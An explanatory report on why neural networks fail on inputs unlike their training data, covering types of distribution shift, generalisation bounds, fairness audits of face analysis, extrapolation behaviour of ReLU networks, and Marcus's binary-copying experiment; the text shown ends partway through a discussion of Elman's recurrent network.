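# Why neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data

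## Training data, deployment data and the populations they come from

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by people. Engineers collect many cases labelled with the right answers, such as emails marked as spam or not, or X-rays marked as showing pneumonia or not. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Neural networks now sort mail, read medical scans, forecast the weather and write text. They tend to be accurate on inputs that resemble their examples, but can go badly wrong on inputs that do not. Researchers study this problem under two names drawn from statistics, "distribution shift" and "out-of-distribution generalisation".

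### How training sets a network's behaviour

Mathematically, a network is a function. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and a set of adjustable numbers, the weights, determines which output goes with which input. Take a spam filter small enough to work by hand. For each email it counts two words, "prize" (x₁) and "meeting" (x₂), and computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where a score near 1 means spam and a score near 0 means ordinary mail. Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The first training email, which a person has labelled as spam, contains "prize" twice and "meeting" once. Its score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, and the right answer is 1.

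A loss function measures that miss as a single number. A common choice is the squared error, (s − y)², where y is the correct label; here it is 0.25. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For this filter, the slope for each weight is 2(s − y) times the matching word count, which gives −2 for w₁ and −1 for w₂. Subtracting a small fraction of each slope, say 0.05, from its weight gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.35. The same email now scores 0.75, and the loss has fallen to about 0.06. Training repeats this step over thousands or millions of examples, and ordinary emails that mention meetings will lower w₂ again.

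Real networks have millions of weights or more and pass their input through many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers, but the step is the same. Once training stops, everything the network has learned from its examples is in its weights.

Large systems usually go through more than one round of training. In pretraining, engineers train the network on a very large, general collection of data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word in text from books and web pages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct answers. The system tries actions and receives a score, such as points in a game, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Its training data are the situations the system encountered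 during training. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, attributes a growing share of recent improvements to work done after pretraining.

### Populations, samples and the test set

The population is all the inputs, with their correct outputs, that a network might have to handle in a given use. For the filter, it is every email its user might receive. Nobody can collect all of these emails, so the engineer gathers and labels some, trains on most of them (the training sample) and keeps the rest out of training (the test sample). Deployment inputs are the emails that arrive once the filter is running. A distribution assigns probabilities to inputs and outputs, and the training distribution describes the training data.

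The test sample is needed because success on the training sample proves very little. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a program could score perfectly on the training emails by memorising their labels, yet have to guess the label of any new message. Deep networks have enough weights to fit even randomly assigned labels. The error rate on emails kept out of training is a better estimate of the error rate over the whole population. By the chapter's calculation, about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with roughly 95% confidence.

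That arithmetic assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that drawing one example does not change the chances of drawing any other and that every example comes from the same distribution. Mail can easily violate independence. If a single advertising campaign contributed 500 near-copies of one message, a random split would put some in the training set and some in the test set, so the test would partly measure memorization.

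The first condition causes most of the trouble in deployment. The engineer picks the training and test emails at random from the same collection, so the two samples share a distribution, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that later mail will share it too. If the collection contains no emails in Finnish, the test result doesn't reflect the filter's errors on Finnish. A larger test sample drawn in the same way gives a more precise estimate for the kind of mail the engineer collected, but still no information about Finnish.

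*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the company asked university students to donate blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but differences in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits would have been enough to do so. Testing on a held-out fifth of the samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score, because that fifth, like the rest, would have contained only sick patients and healthy students. It would not have shown whether the classifier could recognise healthy older men as free of the disease, which a useful test has to do.

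Once developers use a test score to choose their next model, the test sample has also influenced that model and no longer provides an independent measure of its accuracy. The usual precaution is to make such choices using a third portion of the data, the validation sample. This keeps the test sample independent, but a validation sample from the same collection has the same gaps. *Generalization*, another chapter of the textbook, states that if distributions may change between training and use, we can't conclude anything about accuracy on the new data without some further assumption.

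### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used several names for the same problem, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They proposed a single term, "dataset shift", for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and use. This report uses "distribution shift" to mean the same thing. Inputs are in-distribution if they are drawn with the same probabilities as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

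Suppose an engineer trains a spam filter on an accountant's email and then installs it for a violin teacher. Let x be the contents of an email and y its correct label, spam or not spam. P(x) is the probability that an email has contents x, and P(y|x) is the probability that an email with contents x has label y.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. (A covariate is an input feature.) The teacher gets fewer invoices and more concert programmes and notes from parents, but the two users would sort any given email the same way. This is hard for the filter because it must now work mostly on kinds of mail that were rare in training.

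Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y), here the overall share of spam, while spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before. Suppose half of the accountant's mail is spam but only a tenth of the teacher's is, and "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail for both users. The proportion of the accountant's "prize" emails that are spam is 0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 91%. For the teacher it is 0.1 × 0.20 / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 53%. A filter that discards every email containing "prize" is therefore right ten times out of eleven for the accountant, but for the teacher it discards almost one good email for every piece of spam.

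In concept shift, the correct answer changes, so P(y|x) differs even though the inputs may be the same. The accountant treats newsletters from music shops as spam, while the teacher reads them. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) illustrates how widely users could disagree. Fifty emails can be sorted into two bins in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a quadrillion, and each way could be some user's honest opinion. No amount of the accountant's labelled mail would reveal what the teacher thinks of newsletters. The teacher's unlabelled mail would not help either, because the messages themselves have not changed.

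Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the label, and label shift only for those where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Spam can fit either category, depending on the definition. If spam is whatever the recipient does not want, the contents determine the label, but if it is whatever spammers send, the sender's purpose determines the contents. In practice, moving from one user to another will often combine both shifts with a change in the right answers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called problems where the mix of inputs and the right answers change together impossible to solve at the time.

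Researchers still use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) counts the arrival of new categories as concept or "semantic" shift, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. Both surveys say shifts can come from biased collection, in which some cases are easier to gather than others, and from environments that change after the data are collected. Spammers cause the second kind of shift deliberately when they rewrite their messages to get past filters.

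### Support, coverage and inductive bias

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of appearing. The standard correction for covariate shift depends on it, because it weights each training input by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If notes from parents make up 2% of the accountant's mail and 40% of the teacher's, the engineer can count each such training email twenty times, so that the training data resemble the teacher's mailbox. If the accountant never received a note from a parent, the training probability is zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no such emails to apply it to. More generally, Chen and Xia (2026) state in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where the inputs met in use fall outside the training support, the training distribution does not determine the relation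 between input and label.

The two-word filter has the same gap if we add a third weight for a word that no training email contains. The word's count is 0 in every example, so the weight's slope is always 2(s − y) × 0 = 0, and training leaves the weight at its starting value.

Coverage is the degree to which the training data include every kind of input found in the population, in sufficient number. A single Finnish email shows that Finnish is within the support, but the filter learns almost nothing about Finnish from it. A large dataset does not guarantee good coverage. Some public image collections contain more than 100 million pictures, which is still a tiny fraction of the images that a million pixels could form.

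Where training data are thin or absent, a network's predictions depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. For example, the line y = x fits the three training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at all three. At x = 1.5 the line gives 1.5 and the curve 1.125; at x = 10 the line gives 10 and the curve 730. Predicting at 1.5, between the training points, is interpolation, and predicting at 10, beyond them, is extrapolation. (Some theorists also use "interpolate" for fitting the training data exactly, which both rules do here.) Interpolation is usually safer, but it also relies on an assumption about how the function behaves between the points. If the extra term is multiplied by 1,000, the curve still fits all three points but gives −373.5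 at x = 1.5. A learner that favours smooth, simple curves will avoid that answer, but it will be wrong when the true function is jagged.

Every learning algorithm is biased towards some rules over others. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready holds that any learning algorithm does better on some distributions than on others. Engineers influence the bias when they choose a network's structure and training procedure, often without knowing exactly which rules they have favoured. The network may then learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the wider population. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was trained on images from a video-game engine, which drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector could do well on other images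 from the engine by recognising that texture, but this was of little use on a real road.

### Changing a network's behaviour after deployment

Most deployed networks have fixed weights. In the textbook's example, the maker of a cat flap with a camera trains a detector on pictures of cats and dogs, ships it, and never updates it except in extraordinary circumstances. A spam filter with fixed weights keeps applying the accountant's preferences to the violin teacher's mail, however often the teacher moves the same newsletter out of the spam folder.

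A system could do better on unfamiliar inputs in three ways. The first is in-context learning, which leaves the weights alone and changes only the prompt, the text that a user gives a language model. The teacher might write that newsletters from music shops are welcome, or paste in a few sorted emails as examples, and the model's answers change for as long as that text is in front of it. The second is test-time training, in which the system adjusts its weights using the input it has to deal with, then usually restores the old weights after answering. The third is to make a lasting change to the weights. The engineer runs more gradient steps on the teacher's corrections and saves the result, which avoids training a new filter from scratch. Repeating this as new data arrives is called continual learning. Unlike temporary changes, it risks erasing what the network learned before, because the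 new examples alter the same weights that hold that earlier learning.

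## Why low test error gives no guarantee on unlike inputs

A test score estimates the average error over the distribution that supplied the test examples. Probability theory shows that this estimate is very reliable, but the result doesn't extend to inputs from other distributions.

### What a test sample guarantees

Suppose an engineer has finished training a classifier and runs it on n new examples. Each result counts as 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the test error is the average of these numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its true value. The chance that the test error differs from the error over the whole distribution by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives

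t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, t is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. With at least 95% confidence, a classifier that gets 5% of those examples wrong has a true error between 3.6% and 6.4%. This margin is wider than the one percentage point given earlier because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size and does not rely on an approximation. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

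This guarantee does not depend on the size or structure of the network, provided that the test examples are independent and were not used to choose the classifier. Guarantees in learning theory commonly take the form given by Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample error and the true error lie within ε of each other. Both errors refer to the same distribution, and the formula has no term for any other.

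### A small group inside a good average

Suppose a classifier's training population is 95% group A and 5% group B. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of group A and 30% of group B, its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If a customer uses it where the groups are equally common, the error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, although neither the classifier nor the people in either group have changed. A test sample of 10,000 from the training population would have estimated the 3.4% correctly. It would also have contained about 500 people from group B, so counting errors by group would have revealed the problem.

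Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did that count for commercial software in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces male or female. Two commonly used test sets, IJB-A and Adience, were roughly 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so lighter faces largely determined the score on them. The table gives the error rates from *Gender Shades*, and its last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a repeat audit by Raji and Buolamwini.

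| Product | Everyone | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, repeat audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The companies had not published their training data, so the audit could show that the errors were unequal but not why. Poor coverage in that data is a likely cause. When Microsoft announced an improved version in June 2018, it credited broader training data, though it had also revised the classifier. The companies also knew by then which test they had done badly on, so part of the gain may be limited to that kind of photograph. Raji and Buolamwini tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women.

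A full repeat is no longer possible, because IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender feature. Later studies measured other tasks. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph and found that errors were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. The gap has narrowed in some products, but face analysis still does not work equally well for everyone.

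### Reweighting the examples

An engineer who knows the new mix of groups can use importance weighting, the reweighting described in the previous section. For 1,000 labelled examples, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, the weights are 0.50 / 0.95 ≈ 0.526 for group A and 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 for group B. The weighted error is (950 × 0.526 × 2% + 50 × 10 × 30%) / 1,000, which gives the correct 16%.

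The correction makes the estimate less precise. A common way to measure this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²), or about 190, so the 1,000 weighted examples give roughly the same precision as 190 drawn from the new mix. The 50 people from group B carry half of the total weight. If the engineer uses the same weights in training, one mislabelled person from group B counts as much as 19 mislabelled people from group A.

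If a third group, C, makes up 20% of the people the model is used on but none of the training data, its weight (share in use divided by share in training) is 0.20 / 0, which is undefined. If groups A and B split the other 80% equally, their average error of 16% contributes 0.8 × 16% = 12.8 percentage points to the total. Group C could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the total error is between 12.8% and 32.8%, and the existing data cannot narrow that range.

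### The Ben-David bound

Real inputs seldom fall into two tidy groups with known shares. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), gave a bound that does not need them. In this literature the training distribution is the source and the distribution met in use is the target. Let H be a class of two-way classifiers, such as all those that one network could become under different settings of its weights. For every classifier h in H,

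target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The middle term uses the HΔH-divergence, d. The set of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree has one probability under the source and another under the target. The largest gap between these probabilities, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ d. Because d depends only on inputs, an engineer can in principle estimate it from unlabelled data. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can have. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

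To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

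For groups A and B, suppose H contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly group B. That group's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50, so ½ d is 0.45, and the bound is at least 3.4% + 45% = 48.4%, about three times the true error of 16%. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every classifier in H, including one that is wrong on every member of group B.

### Why unlabelled target data may not be enough

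Calculating λ requires target labels, because it depends on the target error of candidate classifiers. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Lu and colleagues showed that an algorithm cannot always make up for the lack of these labels. Suppose the source inputs are the numbers 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 0.98, all labelled 1, and the target inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99. Let H be the classifiers that split the number line at one cut-off point. The two sets alternate so closely that ½ d is at most 0.02. A classifier that always answers 1 has no source error. If the target labels are all 1, λ is zero and the classifier is always right on the target inputs. If they are all 0, λ is 1 and the classifier is always wrong on them. Both cases count as covariate shift, because no number occurs in both sets and so none has two labels. The source labels and the unlabelled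 target inputs are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart.

A small λ is also not enough without a small divergence. Even if some classifier does well on both distributions, the source labels may not identify it. Redko and colleagues list hardness results, and every impossibility result in their list concerns a learner without target labels. The results for learners with labelled target data concern how many labels a learner needs or how well it can estimate the terms of a bound.

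*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) restates a later theorem by Ben-David and colleagues on how much data is needed. The theorem covers problems with N possible inputs in which no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source. No algorithm can solve all such problems to within error ε, with failure probability δ, if the labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples together number fewer than √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) − 2. For black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, N is 2¹⁰⁰, so with ε and δ both at 0.05, an algorithm would need at least about 10¹⁵ examples to solve all such problems.

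Pagnoni and colleagues object that this result has little to do with distribution shift. The proof uses a task in which labels follow no pattern, so a learner can reliably label only the inputs it has already seen. They show that the same task is hard even when source and target are identical. For tasks that are learnable without a shift, they prove that learning remains feasible as long as no input is more than w times as likely in the target as in the source. The target error is then at most w times the source error. With groups A and B, w is 10, so the target error is at most 34%. To guarantee a target error of 5%, the engineer would need a source error of 0.5%. The objection is fair, but the bound gives no guarantee when a target group is absent from the source, because w is then infinite.

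*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) argues that these bounds are too pessimistic even there, because many models work well on targets that differ considerably from their training data. Suppose each input has two measurements, and the engineer knows that one of them is enough to classify both source and target, but not which one. If the first measurement fails on the source, the source data are enough to identify the second as the right one. If both work on the source, unlabelled target data may identify the right one, because target values resemble source values on only one of the measurements. If both still look equally good, a few target labels are needed. In each case, the source and target may have no inputs in common. The guarantees apply to nearest-neighbour classifiers with very large samples, and they assume that a suitable measurement exists. Methods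 that search for such stable features have a mixed record, as the chest X-ray case will show.

### Bounds that can be calculated

In Redko and colleagues' table of bounds, 16 of the 24 entries contain a term that cannot be estimated. In *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2025) attributed part of this problem to mismatched supports, meaning that some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions. One earlier type of bound includes the average difference between an input's source and target labels, which has no definite value when the supports are mismatched.

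Their replacement compares neighbours. A procedure called entropic optimal transport matches source inputs with target inputs, keeping the distance between partners small and adding a small penalty that makes the matching unique. The cost of the matching measures covariate shift, and the average difference between partners' labels measures concept shift. The bound is

target error ≤ source error + L₁L₂ × covariate shift + L₃ × concept shift

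where L₁ is the most the network's output can change per unit of change in its input, and L₂ and L₃ are the corresponding limits for the loss as the output and the label change. For absolute error, L₂ and L₃ are both 1. If the source error is 0.05, L₁ is 2, the covariate shift is 0.3 and the concept shift is 0.1, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.75.

The distance between two distributions is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, because two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. This false distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many examples. Chen and Xia split each sample in two and use the distance between the halves to correct the estimated distance between source and target.

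The 2025 paper trained a small network on one family of enzymes to predict the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state, then calculated the bound for 179 other families, where it closely followed the actual errors. The 2026 version by Chen and Xia trained on 60 families, tested on 120, and attributed most of the failure to concept shift. It also covered two image tasks, measuring distance in the network's last internal layer because the constant L₁ is hard to obtain for a whole large network. The bound followed the error well on coloured handwritten digits. On PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in different artistic styles, it was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

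Both versions need labelled target examples, which an engineer could use to measure the error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for diagnosing the error than for predicting it. A large covariate term suggests collecting different inputs, while a large concept term means the old labels are misleading.

### Straight lines beyond the data

To predict a network's output, rather than only bound its error, we have to look at the function it computes. Many networks use ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A unit is off when z is negative and on when it is positive. Along any straight line away from the origin, the units of a finite network switch on or off only a finite number of times. After the last switch, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the network's inputs, so it changes at a constant rate along the line.

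In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved how quickly very wide two-layer networks approach linear behaviour outside the range of their training data, and found in experiments that trained networks became nearly linear soon after leaving that range. Suppose a network is fitted to y = x² on inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues in a straight line with that slope, it gives 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. The exact slope will vary a little between training runs. A test set drawn from between −1 and 1 would not reveal these errors. The tendency to continue in a straight line helps when the true relation is linear, and Xu and colleagues showed that such networks can then extrapolate well if the training data cover enough directions.

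In classifiers, this leads to unjustified confidence. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. If the gap is half the distance from the origin, the confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers pushes a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 100%. The result needs only a mild condition on the final linear piece, and it holds whether or not the chosen class is correct.

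### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). They found that predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single guess possible without seeing the input. For squared error, that guess is the average training label, and for a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. If 20% of the training emails were spam, the predicted spam probability would move towards 20% as emails became stranger.

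Their explanation is that unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker signals inside the network. Each layer adds a constant, called a bias, to a weighted sum of the signals from the layer before, so when those signals were weaker, the biases determined more of the output.

The two accounts predict different answers on the x² example. If the training inputs were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average label would be 1/3. At x = 3, a network that reverts to a constant would answer about 0.33, and one that continues in a straight line would answer about 5. The accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, which makes the network's internal signals grow too. A blurred photograph or a sketch has pixel values in the same range as any other picture, but can activate the network's feature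 detectors only weakly. The straight-line results also require a network made of linear pieces, which excludes most transformers, while the drift to a constant is an observed tendency that isn't guaranteed. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning for some unfamiliar inputs and useless for others, which is a problem for the detection methods described in the section on continual learning.

### Similarity as the network measures it

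Pedro Domingos gave a third account in 2020. He showed that, for any new input, a model trained by gradient descent outputs what it would have output before training, plus a sum of corrections from the training examples. Each correction depends on how wrong the model was on that example and how similar the example is to the new input. This similarity measure, called a kernel, compares how the model's outputs for the two inputs would respond to small changes in the weights.

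In the two-word spam filter, the score changes with each weight at a rate equal to the matching word count, so the similarity of two emails is the product of their "prize" counts plus the product of their "meeting" counts. The first training email, with counts of 2 and 1, has a similarity of 5 with itself. The step size was 0.05 and the slope of the loss with respect to the score was −1, so the step raised its score by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. An email containing only one "prize" has a similarity of 2 with the training email, so its score rose by 0.10. An email made up only of words absent from training has a similarity of 0 with every training email, so training never changes its score. In a deep network, the responses change as the weights do, so the formula adds up the corrections over all of training.

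Domingos assumed that training takes infinitely small steps and uses all the data at each one. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), Guo, He and Morel extended the formula to training with small random batches and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. The extended formula describes the average output over many training runs, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. They also proved that, once training with squared error has settled, almost all the remaining error lies in directions that the kernel cannot correct. The proof requires smooth networks, so it covers ReLU networks only within regions where no unit switches on or off. It also applies only to error over the training distribution, so the claims about unfamiliar inputs rest mainly on experiments.

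In one of these experiments, Guo and colleagues trained a network of six ReLU units to compute y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six units started with a switching point of 1, inside the training range, the test error fell steadily. When one unit started with a switching point of 2, no training input ever turned it on. Its slope was zero at every step, like that of the word no training email contained, so its weights kept their starting values. Beyond x = 2 the unit switched on and added its untrained output to the answer, and the test error stayed higher. If its output weight had started at 0.5, for example, a network that was otherwise perfect would give 10 at x = 4 instead of 9. Training can't change a unit that no example turns on, so the straight line from the edge of the data is reliable only up to the next switching point.

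Results on images were similar. When the kernel was trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, its features separated those five digits clearly but did not form distinct clusters for the digits 5 to 9, not even for 7, which resembles 1. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognised printed versions of seven of them fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher for printed digits that were more similar to the training digits, though the test used only ten printed images of each digit.

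The kernel also shows why ordinary distance can mislead. Guo and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle from points inside a slightly smaller disc. The 100 training points nearest to a chosen point came from both classes when ranked by ordinary distance, but mostly from the chosen point's class when ranked by the trained network's kernel. An input can therefore be close to training points by ordinary distance even though training on them does little to correct the network's output for that input.

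This account is consistent with both the straight lines and the constants. The network's output on a very large input is more sensitive to changes in the weights, so the input can have a large similarity to the training examples, and the output can then grow too. An input that produces almost no internal signal still shares the final layer's bias with every training example, and that bias can be close to the average label. An input with no similarity to any example keeps the output it had before training. The formula does not determine in advance which of these will happen, because the similarities depend on the whole course of training and have to be computed for each network.

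## A network that copies even binary numbers but not odd ones

If an input is always zero during training, gradient descent leaves the weights on that input at their starting values, as happened with the spam filter's unused word. In the 1990s the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus showed that this can stop a network from learning a rule as simple as copying a row of digits. He took this as evidence that human minds work differently from the neural networks of the time. Other researchers accepted the result but disagreed about what it meant, and some later built networks that pass his test.

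### The copying experiment

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had 10 input units, one for each digit, 10 output units, and 10 hidden units between them. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. He then trained it on only the 512 even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and it failed to copy the odd ones. Given ten ones, it returned nine ones followed by a 0.

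The network still failed when he changed the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples. In informal tests with five-digit numbers, however, adults consistently predicted that 11111 would give 11111, although every example they had seen ended in 0.

"Copy all ten digits" and "copy the first nine and write 0" fit the even numbers equally well, so the choice between them depends on inductive bias, and people and the network have different biases here. Marcus did not call the network's answer wrong in any absolute sense.

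He found the same problem in a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it could not complete "a blicket is a". Depending on its random starting weights, it predicted "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word strongly in others.

### The training space

Marcus introduced the term "training space" to describe these failures. The training space contains every input made up only of feature values that occurred in training. If each feature is a binary digit and the training inputs are 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the training space, because each of its digits occurred in the same position in at least one training input. The input 110 is outside, because neither training input had a 0 in third place.

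The training space can therefore be larger than the support of the training distribution, which in this example contains only 101 and 011. Marcus accepted that networks can often, though not always, handle new inputs inside the space. He claimed that the standard networks of the time could not extend a rule like copying beyond it. In the copying experiment, all 512 odd numbers are outside the space because one feature value, a 1 in last place, never appears in training.

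The boundary depends on how the engineer encodes the input. If a single input unit received the whole number as a quantity, 7 would lie between 6 and 8, and one connection with a weight of 1 would copy any number. Marcus objected that an engineer who chose this design would have built in the rule the network was supposed to learn.

### Why the last digit never transfers

For a connection into an output unit, the training procedure changes the weight by

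learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

where the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). The last two factors come from the logistic function, which squeezes a unit's total input into the range from 0 to 1. Connections into hidden units have a different error signal, calculated from the errors further on, but the procedure still multiplies it by the activation of the sending unit.

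The tenth input unit has an activation of 0 for every even number, so its weights never change during training. When an odd number turns this unit on, the unit sends a signal to the hidden layer through those untrained weights.

The tenth output unit has a target of 0 in every training example. Suppose its output starts at 0.5. The error signal is then (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight to this unit from a hidden unit with an activation of 0.8 falls by 0.01. If the hidden units also use the logistic function, their activations are never negative, so no training step can raise any of these weights. After enough training, the tenth output is close to 0 whatever the hidden activations are.

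The ninth output unit learns to copy the ninth input because its target is sometimes 1. This does not help the tenth unit, because the formula for updating its incoming weights does not include any other unit's target, output or incoming weights. The output units influence one another indirectly, since the errors of all ten affect the weights into the hidden layer. But each output unit still has to learn from its own targets how to use the hidden layer's outputs. Adding more hidden layers solves neither problem, because one occurs at the input end of the network and the other at the output end.

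More examples of the same kind do not help either. Marcus argues that a recurrent network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

### Earlier practice with the missing digit

To test the objection that adults, unlike the network, have seen a 1 in last place many times before, Marcus first trained his network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones. He then trained it to reverse even numbers (in a five-digit version, 01100 becomes 00110). The earlier practice did not help it to reverse odd numbers. The formula accounts for this because an even number ends in 0, so its reversal begins with 0, and the first output unit had a target of 0 throughout the second round of training.

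People who see that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH will readily turn SOC into COS, although none of its letters appeared in the examples. They can do the same with shapes that aren't letters. Marcus concluded that people differ from the network in the kind of computation they perform, not in how much experience they have.

The experiment shows that familiarity with a digit is not enough. It is weaker evidence about experience in general, because one earlier task is a poor substitute for years of copying and reversing many kinds of things. But for networks that train each connection separately, the derivation holds no matter how many tasks the network learned first.

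Marcus also argued that people can apply some rules to any item, and that the networks of the time would have to generalize outside their training space to do the same. Combining these premises with this result, he concluded that the mind must use variables, which are placeholders like the x in "copy x", and operations that work on whatever fills them. He did not reject neural networks, and hoped researchers would study how a network could implement variables.

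### New features and new uses of familiar words

Jeff Elman, who had designed the kind of recurrent network that Marcus tested, doubted that people can handle entirely new features either. He pointed out in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that people cannot see infrared light, and that kittens raised without horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to them. Infants in an experiment may hear new words, but they have usually heard the component sounds before. But to a network with a separate input unit for every word, each new word is an entirely new feature.

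The comparison with infrared does not quite fit the copying task, because people can see the final 1 and recognise it as the same digit that appeared in the other places. The network receives ten separate inputs, and nothing indicates that a 1 in the tenth is related to a 1 in the ninth.

Elman thought it more important to ask whether a network can use a familiar word in a new way. He trained a recurrent network on 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language in which "boy" appeared as the subject of verbs but never as the object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network assigned a low probability to "boy" following "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" as an acceptable object.

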